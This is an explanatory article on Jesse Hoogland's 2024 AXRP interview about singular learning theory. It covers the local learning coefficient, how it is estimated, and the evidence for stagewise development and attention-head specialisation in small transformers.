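# Jesse Hoogland's 2024 AXRP interview on singular learning theory and how transformers develop

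## What does Hoogland say in the interview, and what is the local learning coefficient?

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a branch of mathematical statistics that the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators developed over about two decades. It describes Bayesian learning in models where many different parameter settings give the same predictions, such as neural networks. Since the early 2020s, a small group of researchers has tried to use the theory to look inside neural networks. One of them, Jesse Hoogland, explained the idea to Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. The interview, *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, came out on 27 November 2024 as episode 38.2 and lasts about 18 minutes.

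Filan interviewed Hoogland at the start of the second day of the Bay Area Alignment Workshop, which the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI ran in Santa Cruz, California, on 24 and 25 October 2024. It was one of several short interviews that Filan recorded there. The workshop had 160 participants, according to FAR.AI's report, *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024).

Hoogland, a theoretical physicist by training, was then executive director of Timaeus, a research organisation about a year old. According to its review of 2024, Timaeus began in October 2023 with four people and $145,000, and had grown to eight people with around $2.5 million for 2025. Hoogland says that Daniel Murfet, the University of Melbourne mathematician who first proposed applying SLT to AI alignment, worked on the theory with his students, while Timaeus trained models, ran experiments and tried to get the tools working on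 large models quickly. Timaeus also did outreach, which Hoogland describes as giving talks, running conferences and walking up to other researchers to ask what SLT could do for them. Hoogland and Murfet have since moved together to a larger nonprofit called Sequent, now renamed Resolution. People from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute founded it in June 2026, as Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461*.

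### Weights, loss and a very small transformer

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is high when it gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss landscape is a map where each point is a possible setting of the weights and the altitude is the loss at that setting. The map has one dimension for each weight, too many to draw, but it still has valleys, ridges and flat stretches.

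In practice, engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes small steps downhill, each computed from a random batch of examples. Watanabe's theory concerns a more idealised procedure, Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all possible settings of the weights, and as data arrive it shifts probability towards the settings that made those data likely. The resulting distribution is called the posterior. Much of what SLT proves is about where the posterior concentrates, and researchers have to check by experiment whether SGD behaves similarly.

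Hoogland describes simplified versions of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. They have two layers of attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one, but lack the other processing blocks (called MLPs) that a normal transformer has between those layers. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model of this kind with around 3 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

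Researchers chose such models because they contain the induction circuit, a mechanism that people already understand fairly well and that a team at the AI company Anthropic had studied in 2022. Suppose a text contains the surname "Marlow", split into the tokens "Mar" and "low", and "Mar" later appears again. A head in the first layer, the previous-token head, has already attached to "low" the information that "Mar" came just before it. At the second "Mar", a head in the second layer, the induction head, uses that information to locate "low" and raises its probability as the next token. Together, the two heads let a model continue a pattern that has appeared only once before in the text, which neither could do alone.

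### The argument of the interview

Hoogland starts from the claim that "the geometry of the loss landscape is key to understanding neural networks". It isn't obvious why this would be so, since the landscape shows only how well each setting of the weights performs, and two networks can perform equally well by quite different means. The interview doesn't illustrate the claim, but Hoogland's 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* has a good example, a "dead" neuron that outputs zero for every input it ever receives. The weights that carry its output onward multiply zero, so changing them doesn't affect the loss, and the landscape is exactly flat in those directions. The shape of the landscape therefore reflects a fact about the network's internals, that it doesn't use this neuron. The hope is that the shape also reflects much less trivial structure.

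Hoogland describes two ways a researcher can use the geometry. The first is to follow it through training. The researcher measures the shape of the landscape around the model at many moments, looks for qualitative changes, and checks whether they coincide with changes in the algorithm the model implements. Hoogland calls this developmental interpretability. SLT makes fairly concrete predictions about which changes can occur, at least for a Bayesian learner, and much of the work is finding out how far those predictions hold for SGD.

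The other is to take a single snapshot of the model and change the data. The loss landscape depends on which data the loss averages over, so its shape around the same weights can differ between, say, English prose and computer code. Hoogland expects a qualitative change in this shape to go with a change in how the model computes its answers on the new data. If he is right, the change in shape would be a signal about behaviour outside the training distribution.

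Filan had thought that developmental interpretability and the programme of applying SLT to alignment were "almost synonymous". Hoogland answers that developmental interpretability is the part of the programme that needs a training history, though he concedes that the two coincide in many cases. Timaeus adds in a footnote to its review that people can also study a network's development without using SLT.

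The distinction is clear as a definition, but in October 2024 research on changing the data was only beginning. When Filan asks what there is to read on it, Hoogland replies that such work is coming, then corrects this to "we're starting on". His examples support a slightly different claim, that SLT's measure of complexity rises with the amount a model has memorised. An attention head that has learned more multigrams (common sequences of tokens, adjacent or with gaps) scores higher. So does a network with a bigger task to memorise, in a hackathon project by Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob. That project used modular addition, where the researchers knew independently how complex the solutions were, and a participant later wrote, in *We have pretty robust measurements of complexity of algorithms from SLT*, that the measure captured this complexity very precisely. Hoogland's third example,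 on networks learning several "sparse parity" tasks, was still unpublished. All three support the idea that the number measures complexity, but they don't yet show that changing the data while keeping the network fixed reveals a change in its mode of computation.

The only evidence Hoogland gives for the developmental half is that "some work that we've done so far shows that this seems to work". Hoogland names no model, describes no stages and gives no figures. The remark presumably refers to the transformer experiments by Hoogland and colleagues, which are much more substantial than such a brief mention suggests.

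The rest of the interview is about the refined local learning coefficient, which applies the measure to one component of a model, to a chosen dataset, or to both. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) used it on a two-layer attention-only transformer in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. Hoogland reports that the measurements changed differently over training for different kinds of head. Together with older techniques, they led the team to a new "multigram circuit", which the model seems to need for patterns such as nested brackets. The team also compared the same heads on ordinary text and on code, which gives a first answer to something like the second question. Hoogland calls the new circuit "every bit as fundamental as the induction circuit", but says the team still doesn't fully understand the model.

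### Counting the good weights near a solution

The whole argument depends on one number, the local learning coefficient (LLC). Hoogland introduces it as a measure of model complexity "which you can see as effective dimensionality", then says it is a richer metric than that but doesn't elaborate. The mathematics behind it is not hard to follow in small cases.

In linear regression, under the usual assumptions, any change to the parameters changes the predictions, and the loss around the best setting is shaped like a simple bowl. Statisticians call such models regular, and neural networks aren't. In Filan's earlier episode, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet mentions the easiest case, which involves a standard type of unit called a ReLU that passes positive inputs through and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling the weights going into a ReLU and halving those coming out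 doesn't change what the network computes. This freedom exists throughout the loss landscape, so we can't use it to tell what a network has learned. The interesting freedoms are those that differ between solutions. The general term for such freedom is degeneracy, the extent to which the weights can change near a given setting without changing the loss.

The LLC measures degeneracy by volume. Start at a minimum w\* of the loss and draw a small ball around it, small enough that no point inside has a lower loss. Pick a tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of all the weight settings in the ball whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As the tolerance shrinks towards zero, this volume shrinks too, and Watanabe proved that it always does so according to the same kind of law:

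V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. The whole number m is the multiplicity, which adds a finer correction that disappears when m = 1, and c is a constant. A lower λ means the volume shrinks more slowly, so more good settings remain nearby at strict tolerances. Such a solution is more degenerate and, in the theory's sense, simpler.

In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) interpret λ in terms of information. Suppose we describe the weights just precisely enough to keep the loss within ε. Halving an already small ε shrinks the target region by a factor of 2^λ, so the description needs λ more bits. A solution with low λ takes fewer bits to specify because much of the detail in its weights doesn't matter.

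### Four landscapes small enough to solve

In each case below, the minimum is at zero. In two dimensions, a square from −1 to 1 in each direction can replace the ball. This affects c but not λ or m.

The first example is a regular case, with loss w₁² + w₂². The parameter settings with loss at most ε form a disc of radius √ε, whose area is πε. The exponent of ε is 1, so λ = 1. Each squared term contributes 1/2 to λ, and a regular model with d parameters always has λ = d/2.

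If the loss is w₁² alone, still with two weights, the second weight is free, like the weights behind the dead neuron. The good settings form a strip of width 2√ε running the full length of the square, with area 4√ε, so λ = 1/2. Murfet's rule of thumb, which is to count the squared terms and halve the number, is exact here. With ten weights and eight squared terms, the LLC would be 4. If every loss had this form, 2λ would always be the number of weights in use, and "effective dimension" would be the right name for it.

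That rule fails for a single weight with loss w⁴. The loss stays within ε as long as w lies between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Moving the weight raises the loss, so it is in use, but the loss rises so slowly near zero that the weight counts as only half of an ordinary one, with an effective dimension of 2λ = 1/2.

The last landscape, w₁²w₂², is zero along both axes, so its flat directions form a cross. From the centre, either weight can move freely as long as the other stays at zero. Filan describes this kind of degeneracy in the conversation with Murfet. The good settings fill a thin region along the arms of the cross, with an area of 2√ε·log(1/ε) + 4√ε. As ε shrinks, the first term dominates, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The exponent is the same as for the strip, but the region is larger. At ε = 0.0001, the strip has an area of 0.04 and the cross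 about 0.22. Along the arms, away from the centre, the landscape looks like a strip again and m drops back to 1.

| Loss | Volume within ε | λ | m | Half the rank of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁² (w₂ unused) | 4√ε | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ (one weight) | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| w₁²w₂² | 2√ε·log(1/ε) + 4√ε | 1/2 | 2 | 0 |

The last column shows what a more familiar method, based on the rank of the Hessian, would give. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes how sharply the landscape curves in each direction. Its rank is the number of independent directions with nonzero curvature, which makes it a natural measure of effective dimension. This method gives the right answer for the bowl and the strip. For w⁴ and the cross, every second derivative is zero at the origin, so the count is zero, as if the loss didn't depend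 on the weights at all. Hoogland and colleagues also object that the rank doesn't distinguish a direction in which the loss rises as a fourth power from one in which it never rises. They give the examples w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, with λ = 1/2, and w₁²w₂⁴, with λ = 1/4, which have the same Hessian at zero.

Steepness doesn't affect λ either. Multiplying the bowl's loss by 100 shrinks the disc to a hundredth of its area, but this changes only c. Picturing the LLC as the breadth of a valley is therefore a little misleading. Lau and colleagues prove more generally that λ stays the same under any smooth and reversible change of coordinates near the minimum. This is desirable because a measure of the solution itself shouldn't depend on how someone wrote it down.

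So "richer than effective dimensionality" is fair if effective dimensionality means a count of the directions in use, because the LLC also reflects how weakly a direction is used. It is still one number, and it can't distinguish the strip from the cross without m. Unlike a parameter count, the LLC also depends on the data. If w₂ matters only for closing brackets, a loss of w₁² + w₂² on code may become w₁² on text without brackets, and λ then falls from 1 to 1/2 even though the weights haven't changed. Hoogland's second kind of question relies on this dependence on the data.

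### Why a Bayesian learner cares about λ

Hoogland and van Wingerden, in *You’re Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* (2023), called the LLC "arguably the correct measure of model complexity". The best reason for so strong a statement is that λ wasn't designed as a complexity score. It falls out of the formula for the posterior. For each region of the landscape one can define a free energy F, and the lower it is, the more posterior probability the region holds. With n training examples, and ignoring smaller terms,

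F ≈ n·L + λ·log n

where L is the average loss at the best point of the region. The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second complexity, but they grow at different speeds. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another and a λ lower by 5. At 1,000 examples its extra inaccuracy costs 10 and its simplicity saves about 35, so the posterior favours the simple solution. At 10,000 examples the figures are 100 and 46, and the accurate one wins. The switch comes at roughly 4,200. In regular models λ is d/2 everywhere and drops out of the comparison, so this exchange of accuracy against degeneracy is peculiar to singular ones. It is also where the idea of looking for stages in training comes from, by an analogy between a Bayesian learner that sees more data and a network that trains for longer.

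The definition is hard to apply in practice because λ describes the limit of infinitely small tolerances, where nobody measures a real network. For a single weight with loss w⁴ + 0.0001·w², λ is strictly 1/2, because the squared term dominates close enough to zero. But it dominates only at tolerances below about 10⁻⁸. At much coarser tolerances, the volume grows as it would for w⁴ alone, with an exponent near 1/4. Nor can anyone work out the volume by hand for a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the coefficient by letting the weights wander at random near the trained setting and recording how much the loss rises. The estimate therefore reflects the loss landscape at whatever scale the wandering covers.

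## Do transformers learn in stages?

The evidence that transformers learn in stages comes from estimating the LLC of copies of a model saved throughout training. Researchers plot the estimates and look for points where the curve levels off. Interpreting the curve requires knowing how the estimate works and when it goes wrong.

### Estimating the LLC

Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC of a trained setting w\* as

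λ̂ = nβ · (E[ℓₙ(w)] − ℓₙ(w\*))

where ℓₙ is the average loss on n examples and E[ℓₙ(w)] is the average of that loss over random settings near w\*. The random settings follow a distribution with density proportional to exp(−nβ·ℓₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w\*‖²). Its first term favours low loss, and the number β (the inverse temperature) sets how strongly. Its second term works like a spring that holds the weights near w\*, and γ, the localisation strength, is the stiffness of the spring. In a degenerate landscape the weights can wander a long way before the loss rises, so the estimate is low.

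The team draws the random settings using stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights slightly downhill on a random batch of examples, pulls them back towards w\*, and adds random noise. A step takes about as much compute as a step of ordinary training, so the method is practical for large networks.

Without the spring, the formula gives exactly 1/2 for a loss of w² and 1/4 for w⁴, as it should. The spring changes this. Take a single direction with loss ½μw², where μ is the curvature. The random settings then follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(nβμ + γ), so the loss rises on average by ½μ/(nβμ + γ). Multiplying by nβ gives this direction's contribution to the estimate:

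½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

A direction with any positive curvature μ should contribute ½ to λ, but the estimator comes close to that only when nβμ is much larger than γ. When nβμ equals γ, the direction contributes 1/4 and looks just like a quartic one. In effect, the estimator softly counts the directions with curvature above γ/nβ. For their language model, Hoogland and colleagues used an nβ of about 21.7 and a γ of 100 (their table lists 200). With γ at 100, a direction needs a curvature of about 4.6 to contribute 1/4, and one with a curvature of 1 contributes only 0.09.

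The spring is necessary because without it the sampler may drift to a better solution and even give a negative estimate. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes and uses the usual compromise, setting γ so that the sampler covers the whole minimum but none of its neighbours. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), which proposes a rival measure of volume, calls the localising term "ad hoc". Lau and colleagues conjecture that their localised version recovers the true LLC under suitable conditions on γ, but they haven't proved it or worked out the conditions.

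Real training also breaks some of the theory's assumptions. The LLC is a property of a local minimum, and a half-trained network isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues report stable estimates throughout training if the sampler is pulled strongly enough toward the network's current weights, but they call the reason an open question. This stability is only mildly reassuring, since a stronger pull also means the sampler explores less of the loss landscape. The theory also assumes a loss that adds up over independent examples, whereas a language model's loss includes many overlapping pieces of the same text. Hoogland and colleagues checked this second problem on their smaller model and found that it made little difference.

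The best evidence for the estimator comes from deep linear networks, which multiply matrices with nothing nonlinear in between. Mathematicians know these networks' exact learning coefficients, and Lau and colleagues' estimates matched them in networks of up to 100 million parameters. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) built a stricter benchmark on the same networks and compared five samplers. Plain SGLD was sensitive to its step size, and at the step sizes where its average estimate was right, a significant fraction of its runs diverged. It also consistently underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate solutions. RMSPropSGLD, a variant that adapts the step to each weight, was accurate over a wider range.

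The same paper has a more worrying result from a real four-layer transformer, whose true LLC is unknown. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD failed visibly and returned no number, while plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong estimate without any obvious warning. Theory can't rule out such errors either. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the existing convergence proofs rely on conditions that deep linear networks violate. The 2024 stage experiments used plain SGLD, so their absolute LLC values deserve little trust, and the case for stages has to rest on the shape of the LLC curve and on other evidence.

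### Why the theory predicts jumps

Watanabe's free energy, n·ℓ + λ·log n, is the reason to expect stages. Here n is the number of examples, ℓ is a solution's loss and λ measures its complexity. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 5, and solution B has a loss of 0.05 and a λ of 20. After about 2,325 examples, B's free energy falls below A's, because its advantage in accuracy, 0.05·n, outweighs its extra complexity, 15·log n.

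The changeover is abrupt because the odds between two regions depend exponentially on the difference in their free energy. At 2,000 examples the odds are about a million to one for A, and by 2,650 they are more than a million to one for B. The shift from ten to one for A to ten to one for B takes only about a hundred examples. A Bayesian learner with several such solutions would therefore stay at one for a while, then switch abruptly to the next, becoming more accurate and more complex each time.

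The formula leaves out smaller terms, including one that depends on each region's prior probability. If these terms differ by 10 between A and B, the jump comes about 230 examples earlier or later. With less data, they could matter much more.

Dmitry Vaintrob raises a deeper objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. Vaintrob, who worked on the modular addition project that Hoogland cites in the interview, accepts that the formula is correct in the limit of infinite data. But in the worst case, the data needed to reach that limit grow exponentially with the number of parameters, which is huge in a network. The formula also requires the degeneracy to be exact, and even a tiny squared term changes the limit, as in w⁴ + 0.0001·w².

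Vaintrob concedes that worst cases often don't occur in practice, so the argument relies on two examples. In the first, a network learns modular addition, and a different theory, from physics, predicts its free energy. To first order, the network behaves as though each neuron's weights were drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and no single degenerate point controls the result. In the second, a two-layer linear network learns to reproduce a matrix. SLT's formula applies if some of the matrix's components have a strength of exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In the weight matrices of real networks, the strengths decrease gradually, and Vaintrob finds that the formula then fails to predict even the rate at which free energy grows with the amount of data.

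If this is right, it undermines the explanation more than the measurements. Vaintrob calls the estimated LLC a "heat capacity", the physicist's name for the same quantity, and praises the experiments that use it, including some by Timaeus. That reading seems fair, because Hoogland and colleagues sampled at one fixed temperature, far from any limit, and so measured how much the loss rises when noise of a certain strength perturbs the weights. This can be informative about a network whether or not singularities explain it.

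Gradient descent also differs from Bayesian learning. Unlike a Bayesian learner, SGD never compares two distant regions, and its progress is measured in steps, which aren't the same as n. Hoogland and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Zhongtian Chen and others trained small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Both SGD and the Bayesian posterior switched rapidly between ways of encoding the input, and the estimated LLC changed suddenly when they switched.

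### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained their two-layer, attention-only model on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They estimated the LLC at many points in training, which took about 200 hours on one A100 graphics processor. They smoothed the resulting curve and marked a stage boundary wherever its slope against the logarithm of training time was roughly zero. This gave five stages, which they compared with measurements that don't involve the LLC.

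| Stage | Training steps | What changes | How the team checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learns which token tends to follow which (bigrams) | Its predictions come closest to the bigram frequencies in the data |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three and four tokens (n-grams) and starts to use position | Loss on these sequences improves relative to other text; removing position information starts to hurt |
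| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form | Two first-layer heads attend more to the token just before |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form | Two second-layer heads look back to where the current token appeared earlier |
| LM5 | from 17,000 | No significant change | The same set of measurements |

The team tested the two kinds of head on sequences of random tokens, so that memorized common phrases couldn't raise a head's score. As the induction heads appeared in LM4, its predictions late in a text improved relative to those near the beginning. On a passage about a family called Dursley, the model got better at completing later occurrences of the name.

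The order makes sense, and it agrees with what Anthropic's researchers had found by comparing finished models of different depths. But the boundaries are blurrier than a table makes them look. Some first-layer heads already attend more to the previous token in LM2, when the heads of the future induction circuit also begin to work together, and the previous-token scores keep rising through LM4. The team drew the boundaries first and then searched for changes to match them, and with stages this long, it isn't surprising that they found something in each. It is more impressive that the first four stages appeared in all five training runs with different random seeds. The last stage split further in three of the five.

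The second model was a transformer with about 50,000 parameters. In each sequence, it saw pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a new hidden linear rule, and it had to predict the next output. The curve again showed five stages, which varied remarkably little across five random seeds. In the first 1,000 steps, the model learned to ignore the examples and guess close to zero, the best guess without them. By step 40,000, it had learned to work out the rule from the examples. From then to step 320,000, it kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on those with unusually large inputs. The team found no significant change in the fifth stage.

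In this smaller model, the team also compared the LLC with curvature measures based on the Hessian, which missed three of the four boundaries. But two of the four were clearly visible in the loss curve, so the LLC's advantage over watching the loss was smaller here.

### Where the standard picture fails

The estimated LLC fell during LM3 and during the regression model's third and fourth stages. In the standard picture, a learner moves to more complex solutions with lower loss, so the LLC should rise. Hoogland and colleagues point out that lowering the LLC at constant loss would also reduce the free energy, but this doesn't explain the timing. If a later solution is simpler and at least as accurate, the leading terms of the free energy formula favour it at every n, so a Bayesian learner would have preferred it from the start. The team suspects that the LLC fell in the regression model because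 many weights near the output shrank to zero, which left the predictions insensitive to many other weights. They describe a full theoretical account as an open problem.

The paper first circulated as *The developmental landscape of in-context learning*. The word "drives" in its later title is stronger than the evidence supports, because Hoogland and colleagues watched degeneracy and structure change together but didn't alter one to see whether the other followed. They leave the search for a causal connection to future work. They also present the two models as case studies and say that other architectures, data or training settings may produce different stages.

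Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tested the theory more precisely in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, because they knew in advance which two solutions were competing. They used the same kind of regression problem but drew the hidden rules from a fixed list of M. A model can memorise the list and work out which rule fits the examples best, or it can use ridge regression, a standard method that works for any linear rule but is slightly less accurate for those on the list.

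With few rules, the models went straight to memorising. With 16 to 128 rules, they approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, so their performance on new rules improved and then got worse. Other researchers had already observed this. Carroll and colleagues explain it by the same trade-off as between A and B above, with ridge regression as the simple solution and memorising as the accurate one. This explanation requires memorising to have the higher LLC when there are enough rules. In the trained models, the LLC of the memorising solution rose with M and overtook that of ridge regression at about the value of M where models began to approach ridge regression first.

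This is better evidence than a match between stages and measurements, since the LLCs could have come out in the wrong order. But it has two weaknesses. The LLC of the memorising models stopped rising once the list had more than 32 rules, which surprised the team and may mean that these models only partly memorised the list. And with 362 rules or more, the models never moved away from ridge regression, although a Bayesian learner would always do so eventually. Carroll and colleagues consider several explanations, including too little training and a real difference between SGD and Bayesian learning, but don't settle on one.

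In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues extended the idea to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. They proved a version of the free energy formula in which regret, the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best possible one, replaces the loss. The proof covers an idealised Bayesian learner under certain conditions, and the connection to SGD is still an open problem. They then trained a network to steer a mouse to cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner but could otherwise be anywhere.

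At first the mouse went up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it still moved only up or left but passed through the cheese when it could, and in the end it went straight to the cheese. At each transition the regret dropped sharply and the estimated LLC jumped, as the theory predicts. In the final phase, however, the LLC drifted down in every run while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute the drift to a change in how the weights represent the same policy. A change in the LLC can therefore indicate a change inside a network without indicating that the network will act differently.

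## What did the refined coefficient reveal about attention heads?

A change in the LLC of a whole network doesn't show which part changed, so the refined LLC measures components separately. Wang and colleagues applied it to the training run in which Hoogland and colleagues had found five stages, and published the work in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

### Two ways to refine the coefficient

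The weight-refined LLC of an attention head is defined with every other weight in the network held constant. The volume in the definition then includes only the settings of the head's own weights that keep the loss within ε of its trained value. SGLD works as before but updates only the head's weights.

For the data-refined LLC, researchers compute the loss on a different dataset. The sampler's downhill steps then follow this new loss, and the researchers average the same loss over the weight settings the sampler visits. They can combine this with the weight refinement to measure, for example, one head's LLC on computer code.

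The refined LLCs of separate heads needn't add up to the value for those heads together. Suppose two weights have the loss (w₁ + w₂)². A change in one can cancel a change in the other, so the low-loss settings form a strip and λ = 1/2 for the pair. If we freeze either weight at zero, the loss for the other is w², which also has λ = 1/2, so the separate values add up to 1. A head's refined LLC describes how tightly the loss constrains its weights when the rest of the network is held fixed.

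Wang and colleagues used an nβ of 30 and a γ of 200, so a direction needs a curvature of about 6.7 to contribute 1/4 to the estimate. The team doesn't vouch for the absolute values but has "reason to believe" that the order of the heads is correct. The assumption that the weights sit at a minimum is even less plausible when the data changes, because training lowered the loss on a broad mix of text rather than on code alone.

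### Heads of one type have similar curves

The model has eight heads in each layer. The paper numbers layers and heads from zero, so 0:7 is in the first layer and 1:6 is in the second. The team tested what each head does, without using the LLC, by replacing its output with its average output (mean ablation). From 100,000 samples of training text, they collected the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most. They sorted these tokens by pattern, mostly with a program and partly by hand.

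| Type | Heads | Typical role at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | Attend to the token just before; part of the induction circuit |
| Current-token | 0:5 | Attends almost entirely to the current token; role unclear |
| Induction | 1:6, 1:7 | Continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text |
| Multigram, mainly paired expressions | 0:7, 1:3, 1:5 | Brackets, quotation marks, "neither … nor" |
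| Other multigram | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 1:0, 1:1, 1:2, 1:4 | Set phrases such as "years ago" and "Associated Press" |

The refined LLC curves of the heads start out alike and diverge during training, and heads of the same type end up with curves of similar shape. In the second layer, the four clustering algorithms the team tried consistently separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. When the team allowed more clusters, the bracket heads 1:3 and 1:5 formed a pair. The groupings were less clear in the first layer, where the multigram head 0:0 was grouped with the previous-token and current-token heads when there were only two clusters.

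In the interview, Hoogland says that "you can automatically cluster them", which slightly overstates how automatic the process was. The team chose the number of clusters by looking at the curves, and the standard measures of cluster quality didn't work well with only eight curves per layer. Clusters fitted to this run mostly carried over to three more runs with different random seeds, which is more convincing. A few heads were put in the wrong cluster, such as a previous-token head in the current-token cluster.

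The extra runs also differed in their heads and stages. Two of the four models had only one induction head and one previous-token head. In some runs the LLC of the whole model never fell, so stage LM3 was missing, although Hoogland and colleagues had reported the first four stages in all their runs.

### Does the LLC measure memorisation?

Second-layer multigram heads with a higher refined LLC at the end of training had generally memorised more multigrams. The induction and bracket-matching heads had lower values. This fits the idea of description length, because the induction rule works for any pair of tokens, while a list of phrases needs an entry for each one.

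The correlation involves only a handful of heads. For each head, the team counted the distinct patterns among the 1,000 tokens that ablation affected most. This count reflects the variety of the head's most important predictions, which may differ from the amount it has stored.

Panickssery and Vaintrob's modular addition project is a cleaner test because they knew how much there was to memorise. Their networks learned to add two numbers and take the remainder after division by a prime p. In networks that had learned the rule, the estimated LLC rose in proportion to p, at about twice the theoretical minimum of 4p. For comparison, they trained networks on 80 per cent of the p² entries in random tables of answers, which have no rule to learn. For tables of up to 25 by 25, the estimated LLC matched the number of entries seen almost exactly, apart from a constant offset.

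Hoogland's other example is sparse parity, where a network must determine whether the sum of a few secretly chosen bits is odd or even. Hoogland said the LLC rose with the number of such tasks a model was being trained to memorise.

These results show that the LLC rises when a network has more to memorise, but it also rises for other reasons. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, measured autoencoders whose data varied in more and more independent directions. The estimated LLC rose almost perfectly linearly with the number of directions, although these networks were compressing their data and had no table to store. In a footnote, Lakkapragada also describes a wide network that memorised a sine-wave problem and had a lower LLC than a compact model that generalised, but the two had different architectures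 and the wide one had far more redundant weights. So a high LLC alone doesn't establish that a network has memorised its data, and it is safest to compare LLCs between solutions within one architecture.

### On code, the two induction heads separate

If heads specialise in certain patterns, their refined LLC should depend on how common those patterns are in the data. Code repeats variable names and syntax, so Wang and colleagues expected the induction heads to have higher values on it. They expected lower values for heads that store ordinary English phrases. Measurements on code from GitHub confirmed both predictions.

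They also found a difference between the induction heads 1:6 and 1:7 that had not shown up in the ordinary measurements. The two heads finished with nearly identical values on the training data, but 1:6 was clearly higher on code, which suggested that it specialises in repeated patterns common in code. When the team ablated each head, the predictions that suffered most involved punctuation, special characters and other syntax more often for 1:6 than for 1:7.

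Here the LLC led to a new prediction, which a different method supported. That evidence comes from looking through selected examples, so it shows that the heads differ in emphasis but not by how much.

The curves on code also suggested that head 1:7 formed several thousand steps before head 1:6. To check this, the team compared the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th, a score that measures how much the model gains from a longer context. Ablating one induction head leaves only the other's contribution to this gain. With 1:7 ablated, the score finished dropping when the LLC of 1:6 on code peaked, and the same was true with the heads swapped.

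Changing the data without singling out a head revealed much less. On children's stories, Wikipedia articles, scientific abstracts and several human languages, the LLC of the whole model followed roughly the same curve as on the training data, shifted up or down. Only code produced a curve with a clearly different shape. The results are modest evidence that changing the data reveals how a model computes, and the informative ones required both changing the data and singling out a head.

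In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea with susceptibilities, which measure how a component responds to a small change in the data distribution. In a transformer of the same design, the pattern of responses again separated multigram heads from induction heads. Their method also relies on SGLD, so it isn't a fully independent check.

### How the team found the multigram circuit

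A single attention head can learn a short phrase with a gap in it, but more complicated patterns may need heads in both layers to work together. Around LM3, the two-layer model starts to behave differently from a one-layer model. Wang and colleagues reasoned that the layers would probably begin working together then, and that this might displace some of the simpler phrases the heads had stored.

To test this, the researchers needed to measure the simpler phrases alone. They trained a one-layer transformer, which has no interactions between layers, and used its predictions as the reference data. They then defined the loss as the gap between the two models' next-token probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). A head's refined LLC on this loss should reflect how much information the head holds about patterns that one layer can learn.

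Early in training, these values resembled the ordinary ones, but the two sets began to diverge around LM3. The new values started to fall for multigram heads in the first layer while they were still rising in the second. The second-layer values began to fall only in LM5, and by much less.

The coefficient had also dropped sharply for some of the other heads, but the team could easily explain those drops. The previous-token, current-token and induction heads had helped to predict simple multigrams at step 8,500 and later took on other roles. The drop for the first-layer multigram heads was surprising because ablations indicated that they had mainly predicted multigrams throughout.

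Hoogland says that "heuristically" the model seems to be losing information about multigrams in the first layer. The qualification is necessary because the two-layer model's predictions move away from the reference as it improves on the one-layer model. Its weights may therefore get further from a minimum of the reference loss, which could affect the estimates even if the heads lost no information.

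The refined LLC suggested where and when to look, but the evidence about brackets and cooperation between heads came from ablations. At step 8,500, ablating head 0:7 mostly hurt the completion of words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions", and of comparisons with "more … than". By the end of training, at step 50,000, those words were no longer among the most affected tokens, and ablating 0:7 hurt many of the same predictions as ablating 1:5, the model's main head for closing brackets and quotation marks.

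The two heads match only partially. The team's program recognised 98 per cent of the tokens for head 1:5 as brackets or similar pairs but only 23 per cent for head 0:7, though manual inspection found more. Head 1:5 mainly attends to the opening bracket, while 0:7's attention is more spread out.

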